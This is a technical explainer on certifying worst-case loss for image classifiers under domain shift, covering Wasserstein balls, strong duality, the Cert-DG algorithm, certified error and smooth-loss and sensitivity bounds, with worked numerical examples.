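# Certified worst-case loss and robustness to unseen domains in domain generalisation

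## Unseen domains, worst-case loss and the distance between distributions

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from a few sources so that it also works on data from a source not used in training. Most of the models in this literature are image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. A domain is a source of labelled pictures with its own probability distribution. For example, photographs of dogs and horses form one domain, and sketches of the same animals form another. A more practical example, from *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021), is microscope images of cells, whose colours vary with the stains each hospital uses. A tumour classifier has to work on images from hospitals that supplied none of its training data.

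Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) define the problem formally in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Each source domain supplies independent examples from its own joint distribution of pictures and labels, and the aim is to perform well on a further domain. The learner has no examples from that domain, whereas in domain adaptation it has unlabelled pictures from the test domain and can adjust to them. Methods must therefore assume some connection between the source domains and the new one, and they differ in what they assume. A learner can train on a single source, but most research uses several, according to the survey *Domain Generalization* (2021), because a pattern that is stable across many sources is more likely to hold in the next.

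Researchers usually judge a domain generalisation method by training on all but one domain and measuring accuracy on the one left out. The score describes only that domain. A worst-case loss certificate is meant to cover other unseen domains too, by giving an upper bound on the average loss under any distribution within a stated distance of the source domains.

### The benchmark datasets

Three datasets recur in the work on certificates. Rotated MNIST has ten classes of handwritten digits, and each domain is a rotation angle (0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75°). PACS has four domains (photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch) and seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house, person). Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) assembled it in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* from existing photo and sketch collections and Google Images. VLCS is named after four photo collections: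 VOC2007, LabelMe, Caltech101 and SUN09. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains with Wasserstein Distributional Robustness under Limited Source Knowledge* (2022) lists its five classes as bird, car, chair, dog and person.

The table below combines image counts from *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) with the accuracy Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz obtained from ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over all source images.

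| Dataset | Domain left out | Images in it | Accuracy on it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Art painting | 2,048 | 88.1 |
| PACS | Cartoon | 2,344 | 78.0 |
| PACS | Photo | 1,670 | 97.8 |
| PACS | Sketch | 3,929 | 79.1 |
| VLCS | Caltech101 | 1,415 | 97.6 |
| VLCS | LabelMe | 2,656 | 63.3 |
| VLCS | SUN09 | 3,282 | 72.2 |
| VLCS | VOC2007 | 3,376 | 76.4 |

Li and colleagues built PACS because they thought photo-only benchmarks were too easy. They compared the average network features of the training and test domains and found a much larger gap in PACS than in VLCS. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) also describes the shifts in VLCS as subtle. But LabelMe, one of the photo collections in VLCS, has the lowest accuracy in the table, so a small visual shift does not guarantee high accuracy.

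Scores also depend heavily on which domains serve as sources. On Rotated MNIST, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on five angles at a time and reached 99.1% at 45°, with sources on both sides of it. In *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022) trained on 0° and 15° alone, and one of their models scored 92.1% at 30° but 65.6% at 45°. Their sources were cartoons and sketches for PACS, and Caltech101 and SUN09 for VLCS.

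Newer methods have raised the averages a little. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares methods on PACS and reports an average of 83.8% for ordinary training and 87.3% for the best method, GMoE. On sketches, however, GMoE scores 76.7% against 77.1% for ordinary training. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web, does better than either without any training on PACS, scoring 90.6% in *Vicinity-Guided Discriminative Latent Diffusion for Privacy-Preserving Domain Adaptation* (2025). It is doubtful that these domains are unseen for such a model, because web-scale training data may already cover many of the benchmarks, as *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) points out. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the models of Mehra and colleagues, who started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large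 photo collection, and then treated the photos in PACS as unseen.

### Cross-entropy loss

Accuracy counts right answers. Training and most of the certificates instead use a loss, which also depends on the network's confidence. The network computes a score for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. If p is the probability of the correct class, the cross-entropy loss for that picture is −ln p. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, with no upper limit as p approaches zero.

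A model that ignores the picture and spreads its probability evenly over K classes has a loss of ln K on every picture, which gives a useful scale for judging other losses. The value of ln K is 2.30 for the ten digits of Rotated MNIST, 1.95 for the seven classes of PACS and 1.61 for the five classes of VLCS. A model with a higher average loss must be making mistakes with some confidence.

### Wasserstein distance and the ball around the sources

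Bounding the loss on every distribution "near" the sources requires a distance between distributions. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, explain the standard choice with warehouses and factories. Raw material sits in several warehouses, each factory needs a certain quantity, and every route has a price per unit. A transport plan specifies how much material travels along each route, and one warehouse may supply several factories. The cost of the cheapest plan measures how far apart the two arrangements are. For the Wasserstein distance, the material is probability mass. The version relevant here, W₂, multiplies each amount of mass by the squared distance it travels, adds these up, and takes the square root of the smallest total any plan can achieve.

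For example, suppose the source distribution has half its mass at 0 on a line and half at 10, and a second distribution has half at 1 and half at 13. The optimal plan moves the mass at 0 to 1 and the mass at 10 to 13. Its mean squared distance is (1² + 3²)/2 = 5, so W₂ is √5, or about 2.24. The crossed plan, from 0 to 13 and from 10 to 1, has a mean squared distance of (13² + 9²)/2 = 125.

In classification, the distance must also account for labels. If changing a label added nothing to the distance, one could relabel a picture of a dog as "horse" without altering the picture, which would greatly increase the loss but not the distance. Mehra and colleagues therefore define the distance between any two points with different labels as infinite. Suppose that in the example the source has a dog at 0 and a horse at 10, while the second distribution has a horse at 1 and a dog at 13. Only the crossed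 plan is now allowed, moving the dog from 0 to 13 and the horse from 10 to 1, so the distance between the distributions rises from 2.24 to √125, about 11.2.

Because the rule lets no mass change class, two distributions are a finite distance apart only if every class has the same share in both. Real domains do not meet this condition. According to the counts in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*, houses make up 80 of the 3,929 sketches in PACS (2%). They make up at least 182 of the 1,670 photos (about 11%), since that is the count for the rarest class, the giraffe. Under this rule, the sketches and the photos are therefore infinitely far apart, and getting a finite distance between them requires rebalancing the classes or relaxing the rule.

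A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ is the set of all distributions within Wasserstein distance ρ of a central one, here the distribution of the source data. Two distributions can be close in this distance without having a single point in common. This is an advantage over divergences such as Kullback–Leibler, which compare how much probability two distributions give to the same points, because a new domain will hardly ever repeat a source picture exactly. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, call this property key to capturing changes in data.

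It remains to decide what the points are. They could be pictures, with distances measured in pixels. They could also be the feature vectors that the network computes just before its last layer. In this representation space a picture becomes a vector z (128 numbers in the PACS and VLCS models of Mehra and colleagues), and the last layer, the linear head, turns z into the class scores Wz + b. The weight matrix W has nothing to do with the distance W₂. With Q for the source distribution of labelled feature vectors and ℓ for the loss, the worst-case loss at radius ρ is

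L(ρ) = sup { E_P ℓ(Wz + b, y) : W₂(P, Q) ≤ ρ }

where E_P is the average over pairs (z, y) from the distribution P, and "sup", the supremum, is the smallest number that none of these averages exceeds. At ρ = 0 the ball contains only the source distribution, and L(0) is the ordinary loss on the sources. As ρ grows the ball takes in more distributions, so L(ρ) can rise or stay level but never fall. One cannot search the ball directly, because it contains infinitely many distributions, but a theorem called strong duality replaces the search with a much smaller problem.

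Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the idea of optimising against the worst distribution in a set to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how many papers a newsvendor should order when the vendor knows only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf guarded against the worst demand distribution with that mean and variance. A set defined only by mean and variance can include quite implausible distributions, whereas one can shrink a Wasserstein ball by choosing a smaller radius. The worst case has practical appeal in domain generalisation because distance from the sources does not predict accuracy on its own. Mehra and colleagues found that accuracy can differ widely between domains equally far from the sources.

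### Guarantees for one input and for an average

Most earlier work on certified robustness concerns single inputs. A pointwise certificate gives a radius around one image within which the network's prediction does not change. A distributional certificate instead bounds an average over many inputs, and it limits only how far they move on average, so some may move far while others stay where they are.

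The difference can be large. Suppose the feature vectors of four pictures lie 0.5, 1.2, 1.5 and 3 units from the nearest point that the network misclassifies, and the radius is 1. An attacker who may move each vector by at most 1 can get only the first picture misclassified, for an error rate of 25%. If the limit of 1 applies instead to the mean squared movement, the squared movements may add up to 4. Getting the first three pictures misclassified takes 0.25 + 1.44 + 2.25 = 3.94, which raises the error rate to 75%. If the attacker may also split one picture's probability mass among several destinations, as in the construction of *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025), the remaining 0.06 can be used to move a small part of the fourth picture's mass.

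Bai and colleagues treat both cases in one framework. If the distance is defined by the largest movement of any mass instead of the root mean square, the ball reduces to the pointwise setting. For the same radius, the distributional threat is strictly stronger. They also found that distributional attacks need a different design. An effective one leaves misclassified pictures unchanged and uses its budget on pictures far from the decision boundary. A network that resists one kind of attack may therefore not resist the other. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, took networks with good pointwise robustness and trained them further against distributional attacks. This improved their distributional robustness and left their pointwise robustness about the same.

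The distributional version is more natural for unseen domains because a change from cartoons to photographs shifts some pictures more than others, so no single radius describes it. However, the distributional bound does not apply to any individual picture. A doctor who wants assurance about one patient's scan would need a pointwise certificate.

### Four training methods

Most of the certified models in the following sections were trained with one of four methods that Mehra and colleagues compare. Each method adds a term to the ordinary loss on the source domains.

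- Wasserstein matching adds the squared Wasserstein distance, in representation space, between each source domain and the remaining sources. Training thus pulls the feature distributions of the sources together.
- G2DM trains an auxiliary network for each source, a discriminator, to tell that source's feature vectors from those of the other sources. The main network learns features on which the discriminators fail.
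- CDAN also uses discriminators, but conditions them on class information, so that the alignment takes account of classes as well as domains.
- V-REx adds the variance of the average losses on the different sources, which penalises a model that does much better on one source than on another. It belongs with the alignment methods only loosely, since it evens out losses and does not directly bring feature distributions closer.

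### Where a guarantee can come from

None of these methods gives a figure for how badly a model may do on a new domain. Mehra and colleagues get one by bounding the trained model's loss over a ball in representation space. Other researchers compute bounds from distances between input images or from the model's outputs alone. A third group starts from an assumption about how domains arise. Robey and colleagues define the goal as the lowest possible loss on the worst domain in a family. They note that generalising to arbitrary domains is impossible, so they assume that a single transformation model produces every domain from the same underlying data.

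These approaches differ on three questions. The first is whether the computed value is an upper bound on the worst-case loss or only an estimate of it. The second is whether the bound limits the error rate, since a bound on cross-entropy may not tightly limit how many images the model misclassifies. The third is whether a new domain lies inside the certified set. A correct bound is useful for that domain only if it does, and nobody can check this before seeing data from it.

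## Certifying worst-case loss in representation space

Mehra and colleagues' algorithm, Cert-DG, bounds a trained network's average loss on every distribution of feature vectors within a chosen distance of the source features. It works on a network trained by any method, without changing it, and uses no data from unseen domains. Strong duality reduces the problem to a search for a single number, γ, and one small maximisation for each source image.

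### Why measure distance between features

Measuring distance in pixel space can give useless guarantees even for a model that generalises well. Mehra and colleagues used Wasserstein matching to train a network on Rotated MNIST digits at 0°, 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°, and it classified about 95% of the 75° digits correctly. But in pixel space, the 75° digits were about five times as far from the sources as a distribution on which the network gets every picture wrong. Any ball around the sources that is large enough to contain the 75° digits therefore also contains that distribution, so the best possible bound on the error rate is 100%. The pixel distance is large because rotating a digit changes many of its pixels, even though it remains the same digit.

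The features of a well-trained network should change much less between domains than pixels do. Wasserstein matching, G2DM and CDAN already pull the sources together in representation space, in the hope that a new domain will also be close to them there. Mehra and colleagues report that unseen domains are generally much closer to the sources in this space than in pixel space, but they observed this on particular datasets. Training doesn't use the unseen domain, so nothing guarantees that its features will be close to those of the sources.

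The loss is also easier to bound in representation space than over pictures. Bounding it over pictures requires finding the picture that raises the loss most for the distance moved, and the loss depends on the picture through every layer of the network. For networks with the common ReLU activation this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The problem becomes tractable if the gradients of the loss are assumed to change smoothly, but Mehra and colleagues consider such assumptions prohibitive for large networks. In representation space, only the linear head lies between the point being moved and the loss. Certifying at an earlier layer is possible in principle, but it requires the difficult assumptions again, and the sources are harder to align there.

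The size of the feature vector also matters, because estimating a Wasserstein distance in high dimensions takes many samples. PACS and VLCS are small datasets, so Mehra and colleagues added two layers to a standard network (ResNet-50) to shrink its output from 512 numbers to 128.

Some feature vectors in the ball do not correspond to any picture. The worst case over all vectors is at least as high as the worst case over those that some picture can produce, so the bound remains valid but may be loose. Mehra and colleagues tested this on Rotated MNIST, with one model trained by Wasserstein matching and one by G2DM. They computed the certified loss over all feature vectors and then over only those that the network can produce from an image, and the two curves were very similar. This is encouraging, but both curves come from gradient searches, and results from a small digit network may not hold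 for ResNet-50 on photographs.

### Strong duality

The worst-case loss L(ρ) is a supremum over every distribution P in the ball around the source distribution Q. The robust surrogate concerns a single source vector z₀ with label y:

φ_γ(z₀, y) = sup_z { ℓ(Wz + b, y) − γ‖z − z₀‖² }

An attacker may move z₀ anywhere, but pays γ for each unit of squared distance. The surrogate is the highest loss the attacker can reach after subtracting this payment. The label stays fixed because changing it has infinite cost. Strong duality is the equation

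L(ρ) = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ² + E_Q φ_γ(z₀, y) }

The right-hand side involves only the source data and one unknown number.

Half of the equation is easy to prove, and it is the half that a certificate needs. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, set it out line by line. Take any distribution P in the ball and the cheapest plan for moving Q to P. If the plan moves some mass from z₀ to z, the definition of the surrogate gives

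ℓ(Wz + b, y) ≤ φ_γ(z₀, y) + γ‖z − z₀‖²

Now average both sides over the whole plan. The left side becomes the average loss under P. On the right, the average of ‖z − z₀‖² is at most ρ², because P lies in the ball. Hence

E_P ℓ ≤ E_Q φ_γ + γρ²

This holds for every P in the ball and every γ ≥ 0, so a poorly chosen γ still gives a correct but looser upper bound. However, if a computer search stops short of the true supremum, it underestimates the surrogate φ_γ, and the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound.

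A small example shows how γ affects the bound. Suppose that the loss at every source vector rises by 2 for each unit moved in one direction, and that ρ = 1. Moving every vector by 1 raises the average loss by 2, the largest increase the budget allows. The surrogate raises each vector's loss by the maximum of 2s − γs², where s is the distance moved. This maximum is 1/γ, reached at s = 1/γ, so the bound on the increase in average loss is γ + 1/γ. The bound is exact at γ = 1, where it equals 2, and looser for any other γ. For example, it equals 2.5 at both γ = 2 and γ = 1/2.

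We still have to show that some γ always closes the gap. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022) give a short proof of this in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treating the worst-case loss as a function of the budget t = ρ².

1. The curve is concave, meaning that it rises less and less steeply. Take one distribution that stays within budget s and another that stays within budget t. An equal mixture of the two stays within (s + t)/2, and its average loss is the mean of theirs. The worst-case loss at the middle budget is therefore at least the mean of the worst-case losses at s and t.
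2. At any positive budget, a concave curve has a straight line that touches it there and lies nowhere below it. Let γ be the slope of the line that touches at ρ². The worst-case loss at ρ² is then γρ² plus the height at which the line meets the vertical axis.
3. That height is the largest value, over all budgets s, of the worst-case loss at s minus γs. In other words, it is the most an attacker can achieve when movement has a price of γ and no upper limit.
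4. Without a shared limit, the choice for one source vector no longer affects the others. The attacker can maximise loss minus payment for each vector separately, and the average result is E_Q φ_γ.

The proof also shows that γ is the extra worst-case loss that one more unit of budget would allow. The last step exchanges the supremum and the average, which is valid for a finite list of source pictures but not always for general distributions. Zhang and colleagues show that the duality formula holds if and only if this exchange is valid.

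Earlier proofs were longer or covered fewer cases. Blanchet and Murthy were interested in problems such as the probability that an insurer goes bankrupt. Within days of their paper, Gao and Kleywegt (2016) published a very similar theorem in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. Their proof is different and constructs the worst distributions explicitly. If there are N equally weighted source points and a worst-case distribution exists, then there is one with at most N + 1 points. In that distribution, each source point moves to a single destination, except that one may split its mass between two.

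The surrogate is infinite, and the bound useless, if the loss grows faster than the penalty for moving. With a linear head, cross-entropy grows at most linearly with the distance moved, while the penalty grows quadratically, so the surrogate is finite for every γ above zero.

### The Cert-DG algorithm

For cross-entropy, the surrogate has no simple formula, so Cert-DG searches for it by gradient ascent while adjusting γ. For a chosen radius ρ, it works as follows.

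1. Compute the feature vector g(x) of every source picture x, make a working copy z of each, and choose a starting value of γ.
2. For each vector in a batch, take a gradient step that moves z in the direction in which ℓ(Wz + b, y) − γ‖z − g(x)‖² rises fastest.
3. Compute the mean squared distance m between the working copies in the batch and their originals. Replace γ with γ − β(ρ² − m), where β is a step size, and keep the result between a preset minimum and maximum.
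4. Store the moved vectors and go on to the next batch. After a set number of passes through the data, report γρ² plus the average of ℓ(Wz + b, y) − γ‖z − g(x)‖² over all vectors.

If the vectors have moved less than the budget allows, m is below ρ² and γ falls, which reduces the penalty on further movement. If they have moved too far, γ rises. In the example with the linear loss, the vectors move by 1/2 when γ = 2, so m = 1/4. This is below the budget of 1, so γ falls until it reaches 1 and the vectors move by exactly 1. The preset minimum is needed because at γ = 0 there is no penalty on movement, and ascent on cross-entropy could continue forever.

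Storing the moved vectors saves a lot of computation. The network does not change during certification, so each pass can continue from where the previous one ended, and the algorithm converges with little tuning of its step sizes. Mehra and colleagues report that certifying 1,000 points at one radius takes about a minute on a machine with a graphics processor. Plotting certified loss against distance requires a separate run for each radius.

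Earlier methods fixed γ in advance and solved only the penalised problem, which is simpler but does not let a user compute the bound at a chosen radius. Cert-DG also minimises over γ, so a user can measure how far an unseen domain lies from the sources and compute the certified loss at that distance.

The table gives four such cases from Mehra and colleagues. The source domains are rotations of 0° and 15° for the digits, and cartoons and sketches for the photos. For comparison, the last column gives ln K, the loss from assigning equal probability to all K classes.

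| Training method | Unseen domain | Loss on that domain | Certified loss at its distance | Loss of even guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein matching | Digits at 30° | 0.26 | 1.87 | 2.30 |
| G2DM | Digits at 30° | 0.24 | 4.54 | 2.30 |
| Wasserstein matching | Photos | 0.35 | 2.14 | 1.95 |
| G2DM | Photos | 0.45 | 11.23 | 1.95 |

The two training methods do about equally well on the 30° digits, but their certified losses differ by a factor of more than two. Mehra and colleagues attribute the lower certified losses of Wasserstein matching to its objective, which reduces the same kind of distance that the certificate uses. They take the gap between actual and certified loss as a sign that there are harmful distributions near the sources which the benchmarks do not include, and they propose a training method, DR-DG, to narrow the gap. The gap does not show that any real set of images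 would resemble those distributions. Only the Wasserstein matching model on 30° digits has a certified loss below that of uniform guessing.

All these figures are upper bounds only if the ascent found the highest point for each vector, which gradient steps do not guarantee.

### The modified hinge loss

Cert-DG also works with other losses, but the standard hinge loss must be modified first. Let t be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The hinge loss is max{0, 1 − t}. The loss and its gradient are both zero whenever the correct class leads by at least 1. Gradient ascent never moves a vector that starts in this region, because the penalty for movement also has zero gradient at the starting point. The algorithm would return a surrogate of zero even if a short move could produce a large loss.

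Mehra and colleagues therefore use

max{0, 1 − t} − α max{0, t − 1}

with a small constant α such as 0.1. For t below 1 the loss is unchanged. Above 1 it slopes gently downwards, so that at t = 3 it equals −0.2 instead of 0, and the ascent has a direction to follow. They found that the inner maximisation behaves better with this loss than with cross-entropy, and that the two losses lead to similar conclusions. They regard the negative values as harmless because the aim is to maximise the loss. The negative values do lower the average, however, so a bound on the modified loss is not a bound on the ordinary hinge loss.

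With a linear head, one can avoid the ascent. The ordinary hinge loss is the largest of several linear functions of z, one for each wrong class, or zero if all of them are negative. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) reduces the worst case of such piecewise linear losses to a finite optimisation problem. For the squared distance used here, the same calculation as in the linear loss example gives a formula for the surrogate. Each wrong class k has a sum, which is the value of its linear function at z₀ plus ‖w_k − w_y‖²/(4γ), where w_k and w_y are the rows of W for class k and the correct class. The surrogate is the largest of these sums, or zero if none is positive.

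### Certified error

If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the worst-case loss is the highest error rate in the ball. Moving a vector slightly usually leaves its loss unchanged, so gradients don't help find the worst case. Finding it is still easier than for cross-entropy, because it depends only on each source vector's distance from the nearest vector that the network misclassifies.

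With a linear head there is a formula for that distance. Suppose that the network classifies z correctly as y. The lead of class y over another class k is

(w_y − w_k)·z + b_y − b_k

Moving z by one unit reduces this lead by at most ‖w_y − w_k‖, which happens when z moves in the direction of w_k − w_y. The distance to a tie with class k is therefore the lead divided by ‖w_y − w_k‖. If ties count as errors, as they do in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, the distance d to the nearest misclassified point is the smallest of these ratios over all the other classes. The class with the second-highest score need not be the nearest. For example, a lead of 1 over a class with ‖w_y − w_k‖ = 1 gives a distance of 1, but a lead of 2 over a class with ‖w_y − w_k‖ = 4 gives a distance of only 0.5.

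Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) use the formula in *DeepFool*, a method for finding small changes to a picture that make a network misclassify it. *DeepFool* replaces the whole network with a linear approximation, uses the formula to take a step, and repeats until the prediction changes. The result is a good approximation of the smallest possible change in practice, but it may be larger. In representation space the formula is exact because the classifier is linear.

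Once d is known, the surrogate is simple. The attacker either moves the vector to the nearest error, gaining 1 and paying γd², or leaves it where it is. The surrogate is therefore max{0, 1 − γd²}. For a point that the network already misclassifies, d = 0 and the surrogate is 1. With N source points at distances d₁, …, d_N, the certified error at radius ρ is

min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ² + (1/N) Σ max{0, 1 − γd_i²} }

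One can also find the worst case directly. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, show that it is a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable load and can cut items into pieces. Here every point has the same value, one error, and takes up d² of the capacity. The best strategy is to take the points with the smallest d² first and use any remaining capacity on part of the next one.

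Suppose five correctly classified points have squared distances to the nearest error of 1, 1, 4, 4 and 9, and ρ² = 1. The mean squared movement may be at most 1, so the total may be at most 5. Moving the first two points into error uses 2. The remaining 3 is enough to move three quarters of the next point's weight, since moving all of it would take 4. This gives 2.75 errors among five points, a certified error of 0.55.

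| Squared distance | Share of the point moved | Budget spent | Surrogate at γ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.75 | 5 | 1.5 |

The dual formula confirms the result. At γ = 1/4 the surrogates average 1.5/5 = 0.3, and adding γρ² = 0.25 gives 0.55. The knapsack solution is a distribution in the ball, so the worst-case error is at least 0.55, and the dual shows that it is at most 0.55. Other values of γ give correct but weaker bounds, for example 0.70 at γ = 1/2 and 0.69 at γ = 1/9.

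Blanchet and Murthy show that, at the best γ, the worst distribution moves points whose transport cost d² is below 1/γ and leaves those whose cost is above it. Points whose cost is exactly 1/γ may move in part. In the example, the point that moves in part has a cost of 4, so the best γ is 1/4. One can therefore find the best γ by checking γ = 0 and the value 1/d² for each point in the sample.

Mehra and colleagues' formula for the average omits the square on the distance, although their formula for a single point includes it. This looks like a misprint, but it would matter to anyone who copied the formula into code. In the example, using the unsquared distances 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 would give a certified error of 0.70, which is too high. If all the distances were below 1, d would be larger than d², so the formula would penalise every move too heavily and the computed figure could fall below the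 true worst case.

One can also choose an error rate and find a radius that guarantees it. A result of Ho-Nguyen and Wright implies that the certified error is at most α if ρ² is at most α times the average squared distance of the closest fraction α of the points. In the example, the closest 40% of the points are the nearest two, whose average squared distance is 1, so the error is at most 40% if ρ² is at most 0.4. The certificate at small radii therefore depends entirely on the points nearest the decision boundary, and moving the point at squared distance 9 further away would not change it.

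In their experiments, Mehra and colleagues searched for the nearest misclassified vectors with the Carlini–Wagner attack, an optimisation method for finding small harmful changes, instead of using the exact formula for d. They then minimised over γ numerically. The attack took about two minutes for 1,000 points and succeeded on more than 95% of them. Such a search can only overestimate d, which makes the certified error too low. The exact formula avoids this overestimate and requires less computing.

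### Normalised distance

The radius ρ has no fixed unit. Multiplying every feature vector z by 10 and dividing the weight matrix W by 10 makes all distances in representation space ten times as large without changing the class scores Wz + b or the predictions. Training leaves this scale arbitrary, so two models' certified losses at ρ = 1 are not comparable.

Margins, the distances from data points to the decision boundary, have the same problem. In a ReLU network, rescaling can change these distances without affecting how the network classifies any point. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) corrects for this by dividing margins by a measure of how spread out the feature vectors are.

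Mehra and colleagues use the decision boundary to set the unit of distance. They replace every source vector with the nearest vector that the network misclassifies and call the Wasserstein distance from the sources to this distribution ρ_adv. Any transport plan that turns all the source points into errors must move each point at least as far as its nearest error, so ρ_adv² is the average of the squared distances d², and no distribution closer to the sources has an accuracy of zero. The normalised distance of any other distribution is its Wasserstein distance from the sources divided by ρ_adv.

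For the five points, ρ_adv² = (1 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 9)/5 = 3.8, so ρ_adv is about 1.95. A ball of radius ρ = 1 therefore has a normalised radius of 0.51. Multiplying the features by 10 changes the squared distances to 100, 100, 400, 400 and 900, and ρ_adv² to 380. The same ball now has a radius of 10, but its normalised radius is still 0.51 and the certified error is still 0.55.

Mehra and colleagues chose this unit because the distribution exists for a model trained by any method, is easy to compute, and has an intuitive meaning. At a normalised distance of 1 the certified error reaches 100%, but actual accuracy can be much higher than this implies. For a G2DM model trained on PACS, accuracy ranged from 75% to 90% across unseen domains at a normalised distance of about 1.2. However, dividing by ρ_adv hides how wide a model's margins are compared with the spread of its features.

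## Certificates computed from inputs, from outputs alone, or for known transformations

A certificate that measures distance between images has to account for the whole network, whereas Cert-DG does not. Researchers have done this by requiring the loss to be smooth, limiting how fast it can change, using only the losses observed on source images, or randomly transforming each image before classifying it.

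### Smooth losses in input space

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) bounds the average loss over a Wasserstein ball of pictures. It uses the robust surrogate φ_γ with the whole picture x in place of the feature vector z, and does not allow labels to change. (Its ρ is a mean squared distance, so it corresponds to ρ² here.) The paper fixes γ in advance instead of searching for the best value, because a large enough γ makes the surrogate easy to compute.

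Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most L for each unit that the picture moves. Along any straight line, the second derivative of the loss is then at most L, while the penalty γs² for moving a distance s has second derivative 2γ. If γ is above L/2, loss minus penalty curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak, which gradient ascent will find. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ ≥ L because they also allow penalties that curve only half as much as the squared distance.

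When γ is smaller, ascent can stop at a lower peak, as a one-dimensional example shows. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + eˢ), where s is the lead of the wrong class over the correct one. Its second derivative never exceeds 1/4, so loss minus penalty has a single peak for any γ above 1/8. With γ = 0.05 and a source point at s = −4.5, it has two. Ascent from the source point stops at the nearer peak, near s = −4.4, where the value is 0.01. The higher peak is near s = 5.5, where the value is 0.50, so the search underestimates the surrogate by a factor of about 40.

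Most image networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, u), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 0. The gradient of the loss can therefore jump too, and then no finite L exists. Sinha and colleagues also prove that finding the worst perturbation for a ReLU network is NP-hard, adapting an argument by Katz and colleagues. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions with three terms each. For any such list, one can build a ReLU network whose loss exceeds a threshold for some perturbation within a box exactly when such an assignment exists. A fast method that worked for every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. The proof concerns specially built networks, so it does not show that any particular trained network is hard to certify. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth activations such as the ELU, which equals u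 for positive u and eᵘ − 1 for negative u, so its slope does not jump at zero.

With γ fixed, the certificate holds at every radius ρ, because γρ² plus the average surrogate is always an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The bound is tight when ρ² equals the mean squared distance the ascent moved the pictures, and looser at other radii.

The theorem of Sinha and colleagues concerns the distribution P₀ from which the n training pictures came, and not just the pictures themselves. If the loss never exceeds some maximum M, then with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ

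sup { E_P ℓ : W₂(P, P₀) ≤ ρ } ≤ γρ² + (1/n) Σ φ_γ(xᵢ, yᵢ) + ε_n(t)

The last term allows for sampling error. It must do so for every setting of the weights at once, because training chose the weights using the same pictures. It therefore depends on how many substantially different loss functions the network can produce, and for a network with d weights and n training pictures it grows like √(d/n). For a million weights and 60,000 digits, √(d/n) is about 4.1 before any constants, which exceeds the loss of 2.30 from assigning equal probability to all ten digits. Sinha and colleagues concede that such bounds may be too large for security-critical use. They note that drawing the ball around a set of test pictures instead removes the term, but the guarantee then covers only distributions near that set.

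They trained a small convolutional network with ELU activations on perturbed MNIST digits, with γ at about 0.37. It reached at least 99% accuracy on the test digits, as did a network with ordinary training. Loss minus penalty was concave for 98% of the training digits. They then plotted the certificate, without its sampling term ε_n(t), against the worst-case loss they found on test digits. The plot is good evidence that the certificate follows the worst case near this test set, but it does not prove a bound for P₀, because the sampling term is missing and 2% of the surrogates have no guarantee.

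The method also covers only small shifts. A larger radius needs a smaller γ, and when Sinha and colleagues halved γ, concavity failed for more than 10% of the training digits. They describe the method in that range as a heuristic like any other. Domain shifts can be much larger than those the method covers. For Mehra and colleagues' digits rotated by 75°, even an exact surrogate would give no useful bound in pixel space.

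### Sensitivity bounds

One can avoid the search altogether by limiting how fast the loss changes. Suppose that moving a picture by one unit, with its label fixed, changes its loss by at most S. A transport plan from the source distribution to a new one then changes the average loss by at most S times the average distance moved:

loss on the new domain ≤ loss on the sources + S × W₁

W₁ is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. It never exceeds W₂, so the loss on any distribution in a Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around the source is at most the source loss plus Sρ.

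For a neural network, S is the sensitivity of the loss to the class scores multiplied by the sensitivity of the scores to the picture. One can bound the second factor layer by layer. A ReLU never increases the distance between two points, and a linear layer increases it by at most a factor of its largest singular value, so the product of these values is a valid bound. This bound can be far too high. If ten linear layers each have a largest singular value of 2, the product is 1,024, even if no change to the picture is doubled by all ten.

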